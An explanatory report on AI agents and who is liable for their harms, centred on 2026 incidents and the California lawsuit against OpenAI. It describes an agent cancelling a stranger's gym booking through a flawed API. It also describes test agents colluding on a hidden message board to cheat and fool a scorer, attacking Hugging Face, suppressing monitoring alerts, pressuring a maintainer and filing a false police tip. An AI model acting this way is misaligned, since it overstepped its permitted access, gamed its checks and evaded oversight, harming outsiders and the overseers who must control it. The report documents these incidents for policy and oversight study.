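# AI agents that act: who may build them and who answers for what they do

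## What changes when a language model can act?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to act on outside systems. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Once software connects it to an email account, a payment card or a company's database, the text it produces can send messages, spend money, change records and run code on other people's computers. Setting up an agent requires no special licence or laboratory. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes the process as giving a large language model access to tools such as web search and writing it a set of instructions.

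Courts, legislatures and companies now face the questions of who may build and deploy these systems and who is responsible when one causes harm. Both depend on how an agent works, because that determines who could have stopped a given act.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday. The work then goes round a loop.

1. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, sends the model a text. It contains the user's task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The entry for a booking tool might give its name, a line on what it does, and the details it needs: restaurant, time, number of guests.
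2. The model writes a reply. This can be an ordinary answer, or it can be a structured request, which is a short block of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details.
3. The harness reads the request and carries it out with real credentials. It attaches the user's password, access key or card number and contacts the restaurant's booking service, often through an API (application programming interface), the channel a service provides for other programs.
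4. The service responds, perhaps with a confirmation, perhaps with the news that nothing is free at seven. The harness adds this response to the text so far and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches some limit on steps or cost.

The model never contacts the booking service directly. Every act passes through the harness as text, so a program or a person could always review the request between the second step and the third and refuse it. Whoever wrote or configured the harness decides whether that review happens. The booking service receives a request bearing the user's credentials and may have no way to detect that the user did not type it.

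### Reading and acting

Many passes through the loop only fetch information, such as search results, a web page or the contents of a file. An action is a step that changes something outside the model, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending a message. This distinction is clear enough for most purposes, but it blurs a little in some cases, since a search query discloses something to the search company, and a badly designed website may change a record when a program opens a link.

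Actions also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A user can delete a mistaken calendar entry but can't take back an email once someone has read it. A payment may be recoverable if the recipient or the bank cooperates, and a deleted file if someone kept a backup. Reversibility therefore depends a good deal on the system the agent acts on, and on whether the agent's credentials allow it to undo an action as well as take it.

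When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person can check it before acting on it, though people often don't. A harness that runs without approval steps removes that chance, because it carries out the request moments after the model writes it, and the user learns of the mistake from its effects. An approval step restores the chance to check. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security, recommends that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, particularly where other users or outside services are involved. But approving every step uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests in a row tends to stop reading them. Builders therefore tend to require approval for only some actions, and somebody may later have to answer for which ones they chose.

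### From browsing to computer use

The earliest of these systems mostly read. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and following links in a text-only browser. Its developers, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues, noted that following a link can have side effects on a live website, and that the risk would grow as models became more capable. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool requests. In February 2023 Meta described Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar when they helped.

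Language models that could act on outside services reached the general public in March 2023. OpenAI introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, and hobbyists began running Auto-GPT, an open-source program that kept a model working in a loop towards a goal with little supervision. In June OpenAI added "function calling" for software developers, which made structured requests a standard feature of its models.

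All of this still required someone to write a tool for each service. Anthropic removed that requirement in October 2024 with a test version of "computer use", in which its model Claude received pictures of a screen and replied with mouse movements and keystrokes. OpenAI's Operator did something similar inside a web browser from January 2025. An agent could then in principle use any website that a person could, even if the site's owner had not prepared for agents.

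Agents have also taken on longer pieces of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; a few had taken more than 100 hours. Each agent got the client's brief and the input files. Human evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that in testing before release the new models had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible,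 and that they had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step.

The index measures skill at long projects, but it leaves out most of what makes an agent's actions risky. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with other people, and every project ends in a deliverable, such as a floor plan, that a client can inspect and reject. When an agent has access to a live booking system or a bank account, its actions get no such review unless someone builds one in. Skill still matters for responsibility, because people are likely to delegate more to an agent that usually succeeds, and to watch it less.

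### The fitness-class case

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had allegedly hacked a gym's booking system while running an errand for its user. The user, Andrew Bird of Melbourne, is head of AI at the software company Affinda, according to Fox News. A BBC report reprinted in Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* dates the events to April. Bird was using OpenClaw, a popular agent program created by Peter Steinberger, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. He gave it orders through WhatsApp and had already used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants.

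Bird found booking his workouts a chore and handed it over. The agent allegedly discovered that the booking software did not properly enforce its own limit on how far ahead a member could reserve, and it booked him into classes well beyond that limit. (Accounts vary between several weeks and months.)

Later, Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a full class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent allegedly found that the booking system's API did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the one who held it. It tested this by cancelling the spot of the customer who was first in line, which moved Bird up to third, and told him that "it actually went through". When Bird asked it to reverse the cancellation, its reply began "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

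The cancellation didn't get Bird into the class, or even to the top of the waitlist. Shorter retellings are less clear about this. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, for example, says the agent bumped the other customer from the class itself, while fuller accounts say it was from the waitlist. Afterwards, Bird told the agent to write to the software company about the flaw. According to Fox News, the agent drafted the email and returned it to him for approval. Nobody had required the agent to get approval before the cancellation.

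The hack remains alleged, and the evidence for the whole episode is thin. It consists of what Bird wrote and told reporters, together with his agent's messages to him. The company behind the booking software declined to discuss specific security issues with ABC, and Anthropic did not respond to ABC. Bird works for a firm that sells AI products, and Information Age found readers on Reddit discounting his story for that reason. He has since deleted his blog post about it and turned down an interview with the BBC. ASD published an advisory the day after the ABC report, but it relays the report and adds no new findings.

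If the story is accurate, Bird asked a question, and the agent answered it by trying the cancellation function, which removed a stranger from the list. The agent could not undo this, because the flaw that let it remove the stranger did not let it put them back. A model without tools could only have answered in words, perhaps by suggesting that the function might lack a check. ASD classes what the agent did as specification gaming, its term for an agent reaching an objective through a shortcut or loophole that conflicts with what the user intended.

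Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discusses the gym episode alongside the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The gym episode was far less serious, but it happened in everyday use rather than in testing, and the person who lost out had no dealings with anyone behind the agent.

### Who controls what

Several parties shape what an agent does, and each controls a different part of it.

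| Party | What it controls | In the fitness-class case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying language model | What the model is able to do and which requests it tends to refuse | Anthropic |
| Agent builder: joins a model to tools, instructions and permissions | Which tools the agent has and which actions wait for approval | Steinberger's OpenClaw project, and Bird, who set up his own copy |
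| Deployer: puts the agent to work in its own activity | Which jobs and accounts the agent gets, and how closely anyone watches | Bird |
| User: gives the agent its task | The wording of the task and the methods it rules out | Bird |
| Platform: the online service on which the agent acts | Who may log in and what each login can change | The gym and its booking-software company |
| Third party: someone affected who has no contract with those behind the agent | Nothing, in most cases | The customer who was first on the waitlist |

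OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues, gave an early statement of this division in December 2023. Broadly, it recommended that the model developer give models cautious default behaviour; that the "system deployer" test the whole system for its intended use and add monitoring and a way to shut it off; and that the user approve consequential actions and watch for failures. The paper's "system deployer" covers both the agent builder and the deployer in the table. Separating the two is useful because a company can buy a finished agent and use it without having chosen its tools or being able to see its instructions.

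One person can also fill several roles, as Bird did. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it gives up that power over every copy if it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Axios raises the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model, hosts it with a cloud company and then harms another firm. Four or more parties might have to pay for the damage.

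People who commented on the gym incident blamed different things. Steinberger told Information Age that it could have happened with any harness, and that the latest models from leading laboratories would usually reject this sort of behaviour, which suggests that much of the fault lay with the model. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools and multi-step planning without strong guardrails, but she saw the "real risk" in fragile infrastructure like the gym's. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio blamed a combination of the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the broken authorisation.

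They can all be right. The stranger would have stayed on the list if the model had refused, if OpenClaw had included an approval step, or if the booking software had made a single authorisation check. A plain instruction from Bird to leave other people's reservations alone might also have worked. When any one of several missing safeguards would have prevented a harm, each party can truthfully point to a safeguard that another party left out.

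### Four kinds of liability

The law has several ways of choosing among such parties, and which one applies can decide who pays.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A court might find a company negligent if its software lets one customer cancel another's booking. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone took reasonable care, so the customer who lost the booking would not need to show what Anthropic or Bird should have done differently. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrongful act, such as an employer's liability for what an employee does at work. Applying it here would mean treating the agent somewhat like Bird's employee. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product, and a court would first have to accept that a model or an agent program is a product.

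## What have agents done without being told to, and who has answered for it?

An agent in ordinary use may involve four or more parties, but most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in testing, where one company is often model developer, agent builder, deployer and user at once. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote on 3 August that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company and no human told it to. When a developer tests its own model, it is fairly easy to identify the responsible company but harder to say what it did wrong, because nobody there ordered an attack.

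### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures skill at attacking software. Each agent must exploit a weakness in a given program to obtain a "flag", a piece of hidden text that serves as proof of success. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another, but they ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download.

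OpenAI's technical report of 26 August described two earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same system and caused an outage. Whether OpenAI's staff took enough care afterwards depends a good deal on how much of this they understood at the time.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs events between 7 and 13 July. Two of the three researchers belong to METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning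 that the models wrote out as they worked. Greenblatt (2026) also published a short summary under the same title.

On 8 July, according to Greenblatt, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. It set up a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved, and more than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. They soon had a general method of cheating on the test. Their messages then showed that they worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. Over the following days, many of them worked on disguising the cheating as honest work. Some ended their own runs to gather information for what they called the "collective".

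The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. One agent found credentials for the platform and later devised a way to get files out of its servers. Within hours, hundreds of others were using that method and trying to get further in. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the week, and 700 of them joined the attack. At least one agent described the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Most of the activity came from an unnamed internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent". Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%.

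The investigators searched the agents' written reasoning for their motives. The most common was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. Greenblatt found that although the agents put effort into fooling the scorer, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model behaves as it does, but nothing here suggests that the agents had a grudge against Hugging Face or wished to damage it. OpenAI had told them to attack software and to score well, and they extended the attack to a target that nobody had given them.

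Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure from start to finish. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week with its own AI tools, which it also used to analyse the attack. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved. Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI's August document, reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

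The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. It later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the cloud provider Modal Labs said OpenAI's agent had reached it too.

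Published figures for the size of the attack differ, partly because they measure different things. California's lawyers say the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days. On a personal website, Philipp Dubach says the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, a larger group than METR and Redwood counted in their single week.

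OpenAI chose that week, defining 7 to 13 July as the period of the incident, and limited the outside investigators to what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. According to Greenblatt, the agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security compromise went, or how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. Agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, and the investigation did not cover that later activity. The investigators took no payment, and Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

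Their work is therefore good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the company. A court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would want to know who was watching the tests, what alarms existed and what staff did after the outage in early July. The public has OpenAI's own account of those points and the allegations of people suing it.

### Similar cases at other developers

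Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In each, a Claude model got into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code for their own work.

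Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, even though the models were carrying out the sort of task it had set, against targets they had reason to think were artificial. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. In law, recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Nobody has settled whether a model can be conscious of a risk in that sense, but a court would not need to settle it in order to judge Anthropic, because connecting a test to the live internet by mistake is an ordinary human error of the kind negligence law regularly deals with.

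In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in its October analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. The simulation explanation is less comforting here because the rate of attacks did not fall when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Asked separately about such an attack, the same model often answered that it would be harmful.

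So, at least in that scenario, a false belief about the target does not explain what the model did. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so their better conduct may not carry over to situations that look less like tests. In its own assessment of the case, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

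The British case also differs from the others in how responsibility is divided. Anthropic had trained the model, but AISI ran the test, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The maintainer of the software project had not agreed to any of this. If the malicious code had done damage, Anthropic could have blamed AISI's settings and AISI could have blamed the model's behaviour, much as the parties to the gym booking could blame one another.

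On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

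Fortune reported in October that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Police can easily discard a bad tip if they know it is bad, but for two months the only party that could explain where this one came from hadn't done so. Submitting the tip took no hacking skill, and any agent that can fill in a web form can make a false statement to a public authority.

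Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

### How incidents become public

Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim detected it and published a notice. For most other cases, they depend on the company whose agent misbehaved to disclose what happened. Soon after the break-in, METR argued that AI companies should log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder, reporting the proposal, noted that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents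 of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* later covered further incidents that OpenAI had disclosed.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. A developer that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more trouble than one that doesn't look. The totals also leave out how many runs they came from, and eighty incidents in ten thousand test runs would be a far higher rate than eighty in a hundred million. "Incident" can cover anything from an agent opening a page it should have left alone to several hundred agents attacking a company for days.

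Tests are also a skewed sample of what agents do. A developer testing for hacking ability asks the agent to hack, often without the safeguards customers would have, so these cases can't show how often an agent booking flights or sorting invoices will go wrong. They may therefore overstate the danger to the public. They may also understate it, because a laboratory has engineers and transcripts to help it spot problems, while a small business may never find out that its agent altered another firm's records. The gym booking in Melbourne is public because the user wrote about it.

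### The first official demands

State governments responded publicly to the Hugging Face attack before federal agencies did. On 3 August 2026 Brenna Bird, the attorney general of Iowa, announced a letter to OpenAI from 15 states, including Iowa, Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Alabama. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can usually sue companies on the public's behalf under consumer-protection law.

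Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, ensure that no employee suffered for lawful whistleblowing, and stop all tests of the kind that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes the preservation demand as covering everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including the use of other accounts or services.

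A letter like this cannot force a company to stop anything; the states would need a court order for that. The demand to preserve evidence has more force, because a company that destroys records after receiving one risks penalties from a judge in any later case. This matters more than usual with agents, because much of the evidence consists of transcripts, logs and the exact version of a model, which a company might otherwise routinely delete or overwrite.

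Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said the aim was to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer-protection laws. Marshall called the break-in an "AI lab leak", comparing it to a germ escaping from a research laboratory.

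Consumer-protection law is a slightly odd choice, because Hugging Face was the victim of an intrusion and nobody had deceived it into buying anything. But every state already has consumer-protection statutes, which give attorneys general power to investigate and can apply even if the legislature never considered AI agents. These statutes focus on what a company told the public about its safety, so a company can violate them by making a misleading promise even if the law doesn't specify how it should run its tests.

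The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is using its existing powers in a similar way. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The inquiry could give the government some of the internal evidence that METR and Redwood had no permission to examine, though it is not a finding that either company broke the law.

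### California v. OpenAI

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had opened a formal investigation of its own in September. On 30 September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court.

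The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit; OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business; and "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add others later. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" rather than the work of rogue machines because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

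OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. That makes it very hard to claim that anyone at the company intended the break-in, but Bonta presents the same fact as proof of "alarming gaps" in monitoring. What OpenAI's staff knew in May and early July will probably matter more than what they knew during the attack, since a company can be held responsible for failing to prevent something it had good reason to expect.

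In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. He adds that groups of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also says OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

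The complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to Xinhua, the complaint also says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the cases. They may not, because "lost control" is the state's description, and OpenAI might count a brief and harmless escape from a restriction differently from an attack on an outside company. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with "a smattering" of public information and redacted messages.

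The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things a party believes but has not yet proved. Whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state is a separate question about the rules on who may build these systems.

#### Public nuisance

The suit rests on two legal theories. One is public nuisance, which in California law is an interference with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. The traditional examples are physical, such as blocking a highway or filling a neighbourhood with smoke. The harm need not fall equally on everyone, but it has to be substantial and unreasonable. A public official can ask a court to order the person responsible to abate the nuisance, meaning to end it or clean it up.

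For Bonta, the shared right is roughly the public's ability to use computers and the internet without exposure to escaped agents. He argues in the complaint that a future loss of control could put at risk almost any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

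American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, and refused to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products. The OpenAI case resembles the old smoke cases more than either of these, because the alleged danger comes from the defendant's own premises and doesn't depend on a customer's choices.

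OpenAI has at least two plausible answers. It can argue that Hugging Face and the other organisations suffered private injuries, however many there were, and that a risk to everybody is different from an interference with everybody's rights. It can also argue that it has fixed the problem, which would leave a court little to abate. The complaint covers the later incidents because the state needs to counter that second argument by showing that the danger is continuing.

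#### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, even if no competitor was harmed. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular person relied on what it said.

Here Bonta relies on OpenAI's public statements. He alleges that the company assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, while it was failing to follow its internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This part of the case is easier to prove than the nuisance claim in one respect, because a judge can compare the company's statements with its records. But a developer that promised the public nothing about safety would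 be less exposed to a claim of deception. The "unfair" part of the statute could still apply to such a developer, but its limits are less clear.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants the company to return any money or property it improperly obtained and give up profits from the practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

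The penalty could be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000. But the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the violations included very large numbers of individual marketing communications. Bonta could try to count OpenAI's public assurances in a similar way. Even so, the orders may matter more than the money, because a judge could tell OpenAI how to contain and monitor its tests, which no customer or victim has so far been able to do.

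None of this is designed to compensate Hugging Face. Penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns what a defendant took in, not what a victim spent investigating an attack. To recover those costs, the company would have to bring a private claim for damages.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone, he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. In a statement that Smalley quotes, the company said it had notified affected organisations and would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

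The factual part of the reply is sound. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real systems in 2026, and Axios reported that under current systems AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, suing one developer may do little to solve a problem that all of them share.

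The reply is weaker as a legal defence. An official may generally sue one offender before the others, and the attack on Hugging Face is the largest that has come to light. The reply also undermines any claim that the break-in was unforeseeable, because if every major laboratory knew that agents might escape, OpenAI knew it too. A better argument for OpenAI is that part of the state's evidence comes from the company's own disclosures, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI disclosed only a fraction of what it knew, and that voluntary disclosure was already failing.

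By mid-November, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells its users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. Those suits concern words that a person read and may have acted on, whereas in the California case the agents took the harmful steps themselves, against organisations that had never asked them anything. As of 6 December 2026, the California case was pending and no court had ruled on its merits.

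## Who is allowed to build an AI agent today?

As of 6 December 2026, no major jurisdiction requires a general licence to build an AI agent. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need one to build the agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and neither did Andrew Bird to set up the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. China comes closest, because companies there must register many public generative AI services with the authorities before launch. The EU AI Act attaches duties to certain models and uses, but it does not require agent builders in general to get permission. American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed licences and bans, and a bill called the AI AGENT Act deals with registration, but none of these proposals is law.

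The limits that exist fall mainly on the companies that train the most powerful models. Those companies decide much of what everyone else may build.

### Who builds agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, change things on a computer and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills, which ruled out agents that only wrote code or analysed legal documents. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

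Of the 30 agents, 13 were business platforms for automating office work, 12 were chat applications with tools, and five worked mainly through a web browser. Companies incorporated in the United States made 21 of them, and Chinese companies made five. Nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and some Chinese developers used their own models. A rule that binds these three American companies would therefore affect most of the best-known agents, including many that other firms sell.

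With HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms in the index, customers make an agent by filling in a template. A licence requirement for everyone who builds an agent would therefore cover many office workers. Customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot doesn't have a way to foresee every use of the agents they make.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as the results of safety tests and the use of sandboxes. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of missing entries was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat applications, at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety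 tests, and the researchers found outside testing for only three agents.

A blank entry means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. The researchers did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also favours prominent products and is now almost a year old. It ends just before OpenClaw, the program Bird used, became widely known.

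Even the published tests often don't cover the agent itself. Only four of the 30 had a system card, a document describing a system's risks and test results, specifically for the agent. Others relied on documents about the underlying model. But a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once a builder gives it a company's customer records and permission to change them. The main American safety laws have a similar gap, because they regulate the training and release of models.

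### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

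The threshold is based on the computing power that the developer itself used in training. A company that connects tools to Claude, or slightly adjusts someone else's model, falls outside the law however much damage its agent could do, as do Bird and the OpenClaw project.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover models used inside the company, including the danger that one of them gets around human oversight. "Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by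 evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human supervision.

Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

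No official has to approve a model before its release. Each company chooses its own thresholds for danger, and the state can penalise it for ignoring them, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

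### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in the week OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. KQED's reasons were that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

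The text of the law is less clear-cut. Most of its definition requires harm. It covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control, if someone dies or is hurt, and it covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Nobody has reported that the break-in injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage.

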